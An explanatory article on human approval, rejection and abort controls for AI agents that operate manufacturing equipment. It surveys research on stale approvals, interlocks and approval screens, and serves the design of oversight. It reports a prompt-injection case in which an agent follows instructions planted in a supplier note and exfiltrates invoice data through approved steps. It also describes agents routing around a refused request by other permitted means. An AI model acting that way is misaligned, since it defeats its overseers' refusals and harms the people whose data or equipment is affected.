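# Human approval, abort and re-scoping controls for AI-run manufacturing

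## How an AI agent runs machinery, and where people can intervene

Human approval, abort and re-scoping controls let people authorise, refuse, stop or change the work an AI agent does on machines. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions and issuing them through software connected to machinery, such as a milling machine, a chemical reactor or a laboratory robot. Ordinary factory automation repeats a sequence that an engineer wrote in advance, whereas an agent works out the sequence itself, now usually with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It can also change the sequence partway through, when a part jams or a new order arrives. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that the person who authorises the work cannot read every step beforehand.

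### The layers between an agent and a moving part

No agent of this kind turns a motor directly. Its output is text, and several layers of older equipment convert that text into motion.

The first step is planning which parts to make, in what order and on which machine. Supervisory software takes the plan, sends jobs to individual machines, collects their reports and shows operators what is happening. The programmable logic controller (PLC), one level below, is the industrial computer that directly runs a machine. It reads sensors and switches outputs in a cycle that typically lasts a few milliseconds. The PLC, or a dedicated motion controller on a machine tool, sends the drives setpoints, which are target values a controller tries to hold, such as a speed or a temperature. The drives feed current to the motors and correct it continuously so that the axis goes where it should.

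Interlocks are separate from this chain. An interlock is an automatic device or piece of logic that prevents or ends a dangerous condition regardless of what the operator or agent commands. For example, if someone opens the guard door of a milling machine, a switch on the door cuts power to the spindle, and neither the operator nor the agent can restore it while the door is open.

Engineers often number the layers by a scheme called the Purdue Model. Sensors and motors are level 0, PLCs level 1, the operator screens for one line level 2, site-wide production software level 3, and business systems levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), places LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5 and smaller predictive models at lower levels.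 An LLM agent that issues machine commands reaches from the business levels down to the equipment levels. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and they write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Speed is one reason for keeping the layers separate. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a review of AI in manufacturing control, contrasts a cloud-hosted LLM that plans every thirty seconds with a small embedded controller that acts every ten milliseconds. The review recommends using LLMs for infrequent decisions and a conventional, independently assured layer to control the final movement, regardless of what the layers above it use.

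### One command, from order to conveyor

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) put LLM agents in charge of a simulated factory modelled on a real demonstration line. A hexagonal conveyor connects six modules that dispense plates, fit wooden blocks to them, inspect the result, recycle bad plates and hand over good ones. Each module offers a short list of "skills", such as inserting a block or moving a plate one step along the belt.

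Suppose a plate has to move to the next module. Before each call to the model, the software puts a snapshot of the factory at the start of the prompt, showing where the plates are, which belt segments are occupied and the result of the last inspection. Another program removes operations that aren't currently physically possible from the model's list of options, so "inspect" appears only when a plate is inside the inspection module. The model outputs a command to move the plate, specifying the side of the hexagon, the direction, the start and end points and the plate's number. A small server receives the command through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside software. Only this server has the module's network address. It translates the command into a method call in OPC UA, a communication standard used by equipment from many manufacturers. The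 module carries out the call and sends back a report, which the software uses to update the snapshot before the model's next turn.

These experiments stopped at that point because a Python program took the place of the modules. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, describes the remaining steps, with agents connected to a physical laboratory line through a digital twin. The twin is software that mirrors the equipment's current state and offers its functions as callable services. It monitors raw PLC signals and turns a change in a single bit into a written event. An agent reads the event and replies with a command, which a command handler matches to the right service on the machine.

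In Xia's system, a manager agent plans in skills, such as "transport this workpiece", and operator agents break each skill into single functions, such as loading the part, running the motor and moving the arm. A person who approves a skill therefore approves every function in it, including any they never saw listed.

Xia tested how reliably several models gave correct commands in 100 recorded situations. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave the correct command in every routine case but in only 41% of the exceptional ones. After further training on examples from the same production line, it got all 100 right. Newer models would presumably do better without this extra training, but a supervisor who judges an agent by its routine work may still overestimate how well it handles faults.

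To look for faults, Köhle and colleagues tested three arrangements of agents on nine production challenges, running each challenge ten times per arrangement. The arrangements were a central orchestrator directing specialists, a group of equals, and a single agent with every tool. The group of equals and the single agent each fulfilled 93% of orders, and the orchestrator arrangement fulfilled 87%. In one challenge, a stretch of conveyor returned a success message although the plate had not moved. The orchestrator arrangement worked around the fault in all ten runs, the equals in five and the single agent in four. A success message from the equipment does not prove that anything moved, whether a person or an agent is reading it.

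The orchestrator's own bad result came when every block in one assembly module was defective. It solved this in two runs of ten. In the others it sent the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection for about seventeen minutes, until the run timed out. In simulation the worst such loop would have cost about 26 cents of computing. On a real machine it would have consumed material as well, and seventeen minutes is ample time for a person to notice and put an end to it. (The model was a compressed open-weight one that fits on a single workstation card, so none of these figures marks the limit of what agents could do in late 2026.)

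### Scope and the four human decisions

The filter in that simulated factory removes only impossible operations. Placing another plate on the belt is usually possible, so the filter would let an agent start plates that nobody had ordered. The task's scope rules this out. Scope means the written limits on a task's goal, material, machines, permitted actions, parameter ranges, budget and time.

The example used from here on, including all the details in the table, is invented. A workshop has a machining cell in which a robot loads a computer-controlled (CNC) milling machine. A production engineer authorises an agent to make brackets in the cell. An operator on the floor looks after this cell and two others.

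| Part of the scope | The bracket task (invented) |
|---|---|
| Goal | 200 aluminium brackets to one drawing |
| Material | 210 blanks of one alloy, so at most ten spoiled |
| Machines | One milling machine and its loading robot |
| Permitted actions | Load, clamp, mill, drill, measure, unload |
| Tools | Three, fixed: a face mill, an end mill and a drill |
| Speed limits | Spindle up to 12,000 revolutions a minute; cutting feed up to 2,000 mm a minute |
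| Time | Start Thursday 08:00, finish by Friday 16:00 |

At six minutes per bracket, the job needs twenty hours of cutting. That leaves twelve hours of slack, and the job spans at least one night when few people are around.

People can make four decisions about such a task. Approving means giving permission for a stated task or action, as the engineer does on Thursday morning. Rejecting means refusing a request, as the engineer might if the agent falls behind and asks to cut at 2,500 mm a minute. Both decisions respond to something the agent has proposed.

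A person initiates an abort or a re-scoping while the task is already under way. To abort a task is to end it before completion by the quickest safe route, with no intention to resume. The operator might do this on finding that the blanks are the wrong alloy. A hold is a pause from which the same task can resume, while an emergency stop is a machine function, triggered by a single human action, that overrides everything else to avert harm. To re-scope is to change the limits of a task that someone has already authorised, for example because the customer now wants 150 brackets or wants them by Friday noon.

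The four overlap in a running cell, though they are easy to tell apart in principle. When the engineer rejects the faster feed, bracket 83 may be half cut and the old deadline still applies, so someone has to decide whether the agent continues at the old speed, waits, or abandons the job.

### Consent before the act, or a watch over it

A person can oversee the cell in two ways. The workflow can require prior consent, in which case it contains authorisation steps, points at which it cannot continue until an entitled person's decision is on record. Alternatively, the agent can proceed by itself while an operator supervises and may step in. The simplest way to tell the two apart is to check whether the machine keeps cutting when the person is away, as it does only in the second arrangement.

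Writers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", though they use the terms loosely. In a test that Köhle and colleagues call "human-in-the-loop", a magazine of blocks runs empty, the agent requests a refill, and work resumes once an operator confirms that the magazine is full again. The operator is not asked to approve the agent's plan.

Requiring human approval before every action soon becomes impractical. The simplest order in the simulated factory took at least 18 commands. If each bracket also took 18, the whole 200-bracket job would generate 3,600 approval requests, or one every twenty seconds for twenty hours.

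Supervision has the opposite weakness. At the permitted feed the cutter travels 33 millimetres in a second, so an operator who sees it heading for a clamp will probably be too late to stop it. Interlocks and controller limits have to protect against that kind of error. An operator can realistically catch slower problems, such as dimensions that drift over an hour, a pile of rejected parts, or an agent repeating the same steps without progress. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that with AI in active control "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". For such systems they suggest intervention points triggered by a crossed safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change of state. Where the AI only makes recommendations, they suggest putting these through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes.

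People can also give approval earlier. Köhle and colleagues propose that agents develop and test a production program in simulation, then hand it to an engineer, who reviews and approves it before it runs on physical equipment. The engineer then has a fixed text to read, which is a great advantage over a stream of requests. However, a fixed program cannot work out a new route around a failed conveyor, which is the ability the hardest challenges were designed to test.

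### How far such agents are in real use

Most published systems are still demonstrations. The best count comes from *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026), which screened 2,341 publications and kept 88 that described a working agent built on an LLM or similar model, excluding systems that only generate text. Of the 88, 66 were laboratory prototypes or early validations, and eight had come near or reached operational use. Only 19 concerned the control of production and manufacturing, and the most common purpose across the 88 was assisting a human user.

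That count may be out of date, since the search dates from September 2025 and the field changes quickly. It may also be incomplete, because companies do not publish everything they install. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a similar picture in *Industrial Agentic AI*, a later overview from October. They judge that industrial applications are at an early stage and often depend on predefined workflows, with the weakest results in process decisions and control. They rank industrial agents on five levels of capability. The bracket agent would be at the second level, since it completes a well-defined task unaided within a fixed scope and needs a person or a higher-level system when something happens outside that scope.

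Xia's agents drove physical equipment on the Stuttgart line, where people monitored the experiments throughout and could intervene. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on trapped ions, with a human operator authorising the sensitive actions. In machining, the trade in the bracket example, *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes agents that do not control the equipment. They gather simulation results and inspection scans of machined blades and check proposed values against limits, and a human expert weighs quality against tool life and cycle time.

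The most prominent industrial trial is at the Erlangen electronics factory of the German engineering company Siemens, which is testing AI tools there with the chip maker Nvidia. Siemens board member Cedrik Neike says factory automation is at 30% to 40% today and could reach 70% to 80% in future (EconoTimes, *Siemens Executive Sees AI Raising Factory Automation to 80%*, drawing on Reuters and dpa-AFX). His forecast is a seller's, and it covers automation of every kind. Daws (2026), in *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*, reports that the company is developing agents that schedule production, with digital twins checking each schedule before release. Scheduling is near the top of the chain, well above the PLC. Levi's (2026) article from the same project in the Russian business daily Kommersant, *«Окончательное решение остается за человеком»* ("The final decision stays with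 a person"), reports that the fully autonomous factory remains a goal for now.

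## Approval: what exactly a person authorises

Approval here means permission that specifies the actions, objects, conditions and time period it covers. For a single cut in the bracket job, it might read, "Mill the top face of blank 83 with the face mill, at up to 2,000 mm a minute, provided the clamp pressure is at least 60 bar, and start within two minutes." The job and its figures are invented. If the engineer leaves out the action, object, conditions or time period, the agent fills it in.

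Agents can word the same request in different ways, so it can be hard to tell whether two requests are for the same thing. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint between agents and their tools that reduces every request to a fixed record. The record holds the party on whose behalf the agent acts, the target system, the operation, the object, the parameters, how far the effects could spread, and the surrounding conditions. It leaves out the agent's reasons for the request. The software computes a short fingerprint from the record, and a permit works only for a request with that fingerprint. Raising the feed rate from 2,000 to 2,500 mm a minute would change the fingerprint, so an engineer's approval of the slower rate would no longer apply.

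Not every operator response is an approval. If the screen warns that the drill is near the end of its life and the operator clears the message, the operator has only acknowledged the warning. If the agent asks which revision of the drawing is current, the operator's reply supplies a fact. Inspecting bracket 40 after it leaves the machine is a review of finished work, which can keep a bad part from the customer but can't undo the machining. All of these may appear on the same screen with the same OK button. Software that records every OK as consent will record permissions the operator never gave, such as permission to keep drilling with the worn drill.

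Even a precise approval of an action may not cover its side effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The agent does so and the database reports success, but an automatic database rule also creates a notification that nobody approved. The paper's software, EffectMatch, requires the approving side to list every lasting change in advance. It then runs the command provisionally, compares the actual changes with the list, and undoes everything if they differ. It rejected the bad result in all 39 tested combinations of task and fault, and accepted every clean run.

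A milling machine can't restore the material it cuts away. When EffectMatch can't reverse an effect, it keeps the mismatch on record and blocks the work that depends on that effect. A machining cell could do the same. The approval would state the dimension the cut should leave, and the robot would not load the next blank until a measurement confirmed that dimension.

### One action, a plan, or a set of limits

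A person can approve in units of very different size.

| Unit | On the bracket job | What the person sees | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | About 3,600 separate requests | The exact command and its values | What to ask for next |
| A plan | One sequence of steps for making a bracket | The order of work, the tools and the main values | The details of each step, and perhaps what to do when one fails |
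| A set of limits | The scope, approved once on Thursday | The boundary of what may happen | Everything inside the boundary, including sequences nobody foresaw |

Approving the plan is often a sensible middle option, but the agent may change the plan partway through, after the engineer has approved the old version. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a changed plan needs new approval. Zhang and colleagues apply a strict rule that ties each approval to one revision of the plan, so any further revision voids the approval.

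*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) provides the broadest count of the controls that software agents give people. It surveys 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins. The production systems write code, operate computers or do office work, so the findings apply to machine tools only by analogy. Fifteen of the 21 ask for approval while the agent is running, 16 let people set boundaries, and 14 let people write rules. Only five of the papers and four of the plugins include this kind of approval.

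Wang and colleagues sort approval mechanisms along six dimensions:

- the object of the request, such as a command, a batch of commands, a plan, a changed file or a wider permission
- the granularity, meaning how much one yes covers
- the trigger that makes the agent stop and ask
- the answers open to the person, who may be able to edit a request as well as accept or refuse it
- the means of cutting down the number of requests
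- the information on the screen

The most common kind of approval is among the least informative. In most of the production systems, the person approves a single command, typically shown as one line of raw text. File edits and plans come with fuller displays, such as a before-and-after comparison or a readable outline of the plan, but these approvals are rarer. A machining cell that copied the single-command approach would show the engineer a line of movement code and an OK button.

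Many products also offer an "always allow" button, which turns approval of one action into approval of a set of limits that the person never sees written down. Wang and colleagues found that these grants mostly accumulate, and that no production system showed people how far they had widened the agent's freedom over a session. Boundaries set in advance are easier to read. The AI company Anthropic reports that letting its coding agent act freely inside a sealed-off environment cut permission prompts by 84%, a figure the survey repeats.

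The survey's counts don't support its conclusion that human judgement is more reliable than software that infers the user's intent and checks actions against it. The survey treats the 21 systems as a natural experiment and cites as evidence that none of them relies on such software. But adoption only shows what companies chose to ship, and an approval prompt is easy to build whether or not anyone reads it.

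Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Some products prompted the user constantly, while others handed the decision to an AI reviewer whose rules the user can't see. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex prompted by default but appeared to use AI reviewers as well. Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions for the browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. They also reviewed 21 research proposals, of which only three left it to the user to judge whether an action broke the rules.

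### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Someone who approves a job one action at a time may never see the job as a whole. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, because the tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

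The same failure could happen in the bracket cell without an attacker. Suppose the customer forbids rework, so a bracket that fails inspection has to be scrapped. The agent measures bracket 61 and finds one face too high. It clamps the bracket again, mills the face, measures it, and asks to unload it with the good ones. Each of these steps is on the list of permitted actions, and the request to unload looks just like the sixty before it.

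Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen for such cases. A recorder logs what the agent's tools did, ignoring the agent's own account, and tracks which files came from which. The screen repeats the user's original restriction word for word, shows the exact action about to run, states the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps in one place, and links each claim to the logged events behind it. In the invoice case, the combined statement begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The screen leaves it to the reviewer to decide whether this breaks the rule.

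They tested it on 80 volunteers, split evenly between four screens. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
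| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and it is uncertain whether the new screen's arrangement of them helped further. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The participants were unpaid volunteers and half the requests they saw were unsafe, so an operator who sees one unsafe request a month may well do worse.

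Software should enforce such rules where it can, rather than leaving them to the reviewer alone. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues let the same monitoring software block actions by two small language models. Unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other, while each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The full monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 16 for a version that had no memory of earlier steps. When part of the record was missing, however, blocking every uncertain case cut the completion of legitimate work to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. In the bracket cell, software would enforce the ban on rework and alert the engineer to any bracket with an incomplete inspection record.

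### Why a yes goes out of date

The facts behind an approval can change before the approved action happens. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an insurance claim. An agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review approves one of $4,800. Before the money goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was correct when the agent gave it, but it no longer justifies the payment.

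The remedy from Bhadane and colleagues separates the approval, a recorded decision that stays on file, from what they call an allowance, the current permission to proceed. The allowance lapses when any fact it relied on changes, and it stays lapsed even if the fact changes back. They replayed 42 scripted cases with and without this rule. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead by the end, 15 took effect without the rule and one with it. The rule also made more work for people, who had to deal with 14 of 43 proposed actions instead of five. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, and the system they compared against was designed not to recheck anything, so the size of the gain means little, and the warning about extra work for reviewers is more useful.

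How quickly an approval goes out of date in a factory depends on when someone gives it. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied the event log of a job shop, a factory that makes varied small orders. They counted a decision about an idle machine as out of date once the machine was no longer idle. Fewer than 1% of decisions spread evenly over the idle time were out of date after a minute. For decisions made at the moment a machine fell idle, the figure was 14%. After an hour it was between 5% and 43%, depending on how the plant schedules its work. This is one log from one plant, but it suggests that when an engineer takes an hour to answer a request, there is a fair chance that the cell's state has changed.

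An expiry time is the simplest protection. *Approved Too Late* (2026) describes a more flexible method, which estimates how long an approval will stay valid from how close the system is to its limits and how much its readings have been changing. A clamp steady at 80 bar would get a longer approval than one fluctuating around 61 bar.

Faramesh adds a second check after a person approves an action. The checkpoint first compares the agent's request with the written rules and the current state of the system, and returns permit, defer or deny. Defer means the action waits, usually for a person. If the person approves, the software adds the approval to its record of the system's state and evaluates the whole request again before anything runs. If the rules have tightened or the state has changed, the request can still be denied. If the result is permit, the software issues a signed permit for that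 one request, which can have an expiry time and be limited to one use. The tool won't run the action without this permit. An operator can revoke an unused permit, and if the checkpoint fails, the action doesn't run.

Fatmi tested this on one computer with software tools such as email and databases, and no machinery. The full decision took about 2 milliseconds at the median, which is negligible beside a person's reading time. In a million duplicate requests for the same action, none ran twice. (Agent software can also lose an approval or apply it to the wrong thing, a fault that belongs with failed refusals.)

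### When the clamp loses pressure

At 10:14:00 the engineer approves the cut on blank 83, with the clamp at 62 bar. At 10:14:20 a seal starts to leak and the pressure falls to 48 bar. At 10:14:30 the robot arm is clear and the spindle is ready.

The machine has no permission to cut under the definition. The action and the blank are the same and the two minutes have not run out, but the engineer approved a cut with at least 60 bar on the clamp, and the clamp no longer meets that condition. If the screen had shown only "Mill top face of blank 83?", the approval would still seem to apply.

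Faramesh would catch this only if it checks the clamp pressure, and does so late enough. Its second check comes right after the engineer approves, when the pressure is still good. A two-minute permit issued at 10:14:01 would still be valid at 10:14:30. For a machine, expiry, revocation and single use shorten the gap between check and use but don't close it, so Fatmi's claim that they avoid the problem is too strong.

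D'Agati and colleagues ran experiments in which an operator paused a production line just after the software had submitted a command to restart it. When the software checked its own copy of the line's state, which lagged slightly behind the controller's, the command took effect on a paused line in 567 of 1,100 trials. This never happened when the controller made the check itself, in the same cycle in which it would act. A software PLC gave the same pattern, though there the command only changed a stored value and moved no equipment. For the clamp, the PLC that reads the pressure sensor should therefore make the last check, immediately before the cut starts.

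A brief dip in clamp pressure is harder to catch. Suppose the pressure falls to 48 bar and is back at 62 by 10:14:30. A check of the current reading passes, but the blank may have shifted while the clamp was slack, and the cutter would then cut in the wrong place. In the matching experiment, an operator paused and resumed the line, and a controller that checked only the current state ran 285 of 1,000 commands after the interruption. D'Agati and colleagues prevented all of these with a counter that goes up whenever the relevant state changes. Each command carries the count from the last check, and the controller rejects the command if the count has since changed.

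The counter has to ignore harmless changes, because pressure readings fluctuate constantly. D'Agati and colleagues replayed a recording from a hydraulic test rig in which the pressure never crossed its limit. A counter that registered every new value cancelled 37% of valid commands, while one that registered only crossings of the limit cancelled none. An engineer who had to approve every third cut again because of sensor noise would soon stop reading the requests.

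None of this helps if nobody wrote down the pressure condition. In the same experiments, when a command left out the condition that the line must be running, the software released the command after every pause. It stopped doing so once the operator made that condition compulsory for every restart. The plant should therefore keep the list of conditions for each type of action, and the agent should not be able to shorten it.

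The check also covers only the start of the cut. If the seal fails while the tool is in the metal, an interlock has to respond, and D'Agati and colleagues state that their software does not replace one. They exempt stop commands from all checks so that a stop is not delayed. A stop also cancels older commands still in transit to the same equipment. This rule reduced the number of restart commands that went through after the stop from 238 of 330 to zero.

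When the PLC blocks the cut on blank 83, the job goes into a hold and the engineer's approval can't be reused. If the agent asks again, that is a new request. The screen should show the drop in pressure as well as the current reading, because someone may need to check how the blank is sitting before anyone approves the cut.

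## Rejection: whether a refusal stops the work

A rejection is a person's explicit refusal, unlike the PLC's automatic block on blank 83, which was triggered by a failed condition. For example, the agent falls behind and asks for a faster feed, and the engineer refuses. This rules out only the faster cut. The engineer's earlier authorisation still covers the rest of the job, so the agent may carry on at 2,000 mm a minute.

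### Silence, changes and second thoughts

An agent can also lack permission because nobody answered, the engineer wants something different, or the engineer has withdrawn an earlier approval. The defaults below would suit the bracket cell.

| What happened | What the agent may do next | What the machine does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection: the engineer refuses the request | Continue other authorised work, or propose something different as a new request | Runs within the old limits, or holds if it can't continue without the refused action |
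| Timeout: nobody answers in time | Ask again or alert someone else | The same, with no decision on record |
| Request for changes: the engineer wants 1,800 mm a minute for this cut | Run exactly the changed version, once someone has approved it | Holds before the cut in question |
| Withdrawal: the engineer takes back a yes | Leave the action unstarted, or follow the stopping procedure if it has begun | Holds, or stops in whatever way is safe at that point |

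A hold should put the cell in a safe state, meaning that people can leave the equipment without creating a hazard. Here that probably means the spindle is stopped, the robot arm is clear of the machine, and the blank is still clamped.

An agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another route to the same result. The bracket job's scope sets no limit on depth of cut, so the agent could make up the lost time by cutting deeper. If the engineer refused the faster feed because the end mill was wearing out, a deeper cut is no better. The agent therefore needs to know why the engineer refused. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that returns the approver's reason with each rejection and lets the agent do other tasks while it waits. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions drawn mainly from building one harness, recommends a message that names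 who or what refused and confirms that the action did not happen. Joshi thinks a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, but he leaves open whether better wording prevents them.

Software products differ in what they do when nobody answers an approval request. According to Elastic's *waitForApproval*, an approval step in the company's workflow software fails after 24 hours by default. n8n, another workflow tool, has a step that pauses until a reply arrives. If the builder sets a time limit on this step, the workflow resumes automatically when the limit expires, according to n8n's *Wait*. Unless the next step checks for an answer, no reply then has the same effect as approval. Of five agent programs whose behaviour Joshi recorded, four waited without a limit.

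Treating silence as a refusal is safer than treating it as consent, but it still records a decision the engineer didn't make. The agent may drop a request that the engineer would have approved later. The Model Context Protocol, which linked the agents to equipment in the simulated factory, distinguishes an explicit refusal from closing the window without answering. Its *Elicitation* (2026) suggests offering alternatives after a refusal and asking again later after a dismissal. Temporal's *Approval Pattern*, guidance from a maker of workflow software, likewise lists approval, rejection, escalation and timeouts as cases a workflow must handle.

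When the engineer edits a request, the approval must apply to the edited version. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) records fingerprints of the original request, the change and the edited version. The software that performs the action accepts only the edited version, and any later alteration voids the approval. The makers of LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, warn that a large edit may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the action more than once. A repeat is often harmless in office software, but a robot that loads a second blank into an occupied clamp will cause damage.

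Even an explicit refusal may not stop the work in LangChain. A reviewer can approve, edit or reject a request, or "respond" to it, an option meant for answering the agent's questions. If the engineer refuses a cut by typing "no, the clamp is loose" as a response, the software passes the text to the model as the result of a successful action, and the agent may continue as if the machine had made the cut. LangChain also lets a builder require approval only under certain conditions, which the software checks again when the agent resumes. Suppose approval is required only before 06:00. If the engineer rejects a cut at 05:58 and the agent resumes at 06:01, the rule no longer applies and the cut goes ahead despite the rejection. LangChain warns builders that the condition must give the same result both times.

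### Two obligations, and three places to lose them

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether people's decisions control what agents do. They describe each decision by its version (*v*), the actions it authorises (*A*), the effects it refuses (*D*) and its conditions (*C*). Each decision creates two obligations.

- **Refusal safety.** No refused effect may occur after the decision, even if something reverses it later. If *E* is the set of effects that occur after the decision, then *D* ∩ *E* = ∅.
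- **Bounded authorisation completeness.** Every approved action that is still authorised and feasible, and whose conditions hold, must finish within a time limit *H*. If *A*\* is the set of those actions, then *A*\* ⊆ done(*H*), where done(*H*) is the set of actions shown to be complete by then.

At any moment, the outstanding work is *P* = *A* ∖ done, where *A* is the set of actions approved in the latest decision. If an engineer approves unloading bracket 82 and rejects the cut on blank 83, the agent must unload the bracket and must not make the cut. An agent that stops all work after this decision fails to carry out the approved unloading, even though it complies with the rejection.

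A test of refusals alone would give a perfect score to software that never does anything. Deng and colleagues confirmed this with two dummy agents in 100 situations. The agent that always abstained prevented all 100 refused effects but finished none of the approved work. The other agent always acted, so it finished all the approved work but also caused every refused effect.

A decision can fail to take effect in three places. The model may never issue the approved command, the agent software around it (often called a harness) may lose a command the model did issue, or the workflow may send the work down the wrong branch. To separate these failures, Deng and colleagues first let models choose their own commands. They then kept the commands fixed and varied the agent software, and finally replayed workflows with fixed content and no model.

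| What they tested | Approved work left unfinished | Refused effects that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Three models on retail tasks | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| One toolkit, CrewAI, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Public n8n workflows | None, since a workflow had to pass this to qualify | 4 of 59 |

### Models that ask again

The retail tasks involved cancelling orders, changing addresses and exchanging goods. Each model went through 100 situations twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Deng and colleagues judged the results from the shop's records and ignored the model's closing message. When approved, GPT-6.1-Sol finished 96 of 100 tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 finished 97 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished all 100. No model made a rejected change in its 100 trials, but the 95% interval for each model's rate of doing so extends to 3.7%.

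In most of the seven failures, the model went back to the customer about something already approved. In one of these, it had found a price difference that a customer would probably want to know about, so the count of seven slightly overstates the problem. In another case, the model confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on the order.

Deng and colleagues also tested the models under pressure, such as urgent deadlines or an older, broader approval earlier in the conversation. In all 72 runs that ended in a rejection, the models avoided the refused effect and still finished the other work they had permission to do.

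In a larger set of 3,300 approvals, the work was left unfinished 68 times (2%). Restating the exact action in the approval seemed to help GPT-6.1-Sol, which completed all 150 matched tasks with the restatement and 142 without it. That improvement could be chance (p = 0.25 when compared task by task), and restating the action didn't help Claude Haiku 5.5. "Approved: mill the top face of blank 83 at 2,000 mm a minute" is still a better reply than "yes", because it takes little effort and leaves a clearer record.

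### Approvals that the agent software loses

The failures in CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, were much larger and had nothing to do with the model's judgement. They occurred at joins, which wait for all parallel branches of work to finish, or at routers, which pick the next step. The software paused for approval, saved its state, and later resumed with the approval and business records intact. But it had lost the record that the join was still waiting, so the scheduler never returned to the approved step.

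Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of the code so that it restored this bookkeeping and worked through the waiting branches. All 672 approved actions then finished. They made both changes together, so it is unclear whether either alone would have been enough. The 672 runs repeated 42 source tasks under different arrangements, and the loss of exactly 50% probably reflects how many of those arrangements hit the fault, so it isn't a rate to expect in ordinary use.

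Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals in another way. The agent asked for approval to cancel two orders at once, and the customer approved both. When the software received both approvals in one reply, it cancelled only one order. This happened in all three tasks with every model tested. It lost no approvals when they arrived separately, so builders can avoid the problem by sending each approval in its own reply. The kit's documentation labels this confirmation feature experimental and mentions known limitations.

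Whether a lost approval is harmless depends on the action the machine fails to take. If an engineer approves both closing a chemical reactor's feed valve and turning on its cooling, and the software does only one, omitting the other could be dangerous.

### Workflows that ignore the answer

For the last test, Deng and colleagues chose 100 public n8n workflows whose approval steps looked interpretable. They ran each workflow from the approval step onwards and intercepted outgoing messages so that nothing reached the outside world. After exclusions, 59 workflows allowed a fair comparison between Approve and Reject. Of these, four (6.8%, 95% interval 2.7% to 16.2%) carried out the protected action after a rejection.

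Three of the four workflows asked a person for a decision but never checked the answer. Whichever button the person pressed, one sent a customer a reply, another queued a video for production and the third published a social media post. The fourth did follow its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. Deng and colleagues fixed this by changing the word to "Pending".

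All four have an approval step, so they would pass an inspection that only looked for one. Builders can easily make the same mistake in Elastic's software, where a declined request counts as a successfully completed step and the workflow continues unless the builder adds a condition that checks the answer.

### An old yes that runs before the new instruction

In a more worrying failure from the same study, the person changes their mind and the software still acts on the old decision. Deng and colleagues used banking tasks in Agno, another agent toolkit, with 16 runs per model for each type of change, including controls.

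In one type, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then reduced the balance, so the condition no longer held. The transfer still went through in all four approved runs with this change, for every model. In another type, the person withdrew the approved transfer and approved a different one, typing both instructions into the message that resumed the agent. The old transfer again went through in all four runs with every model.

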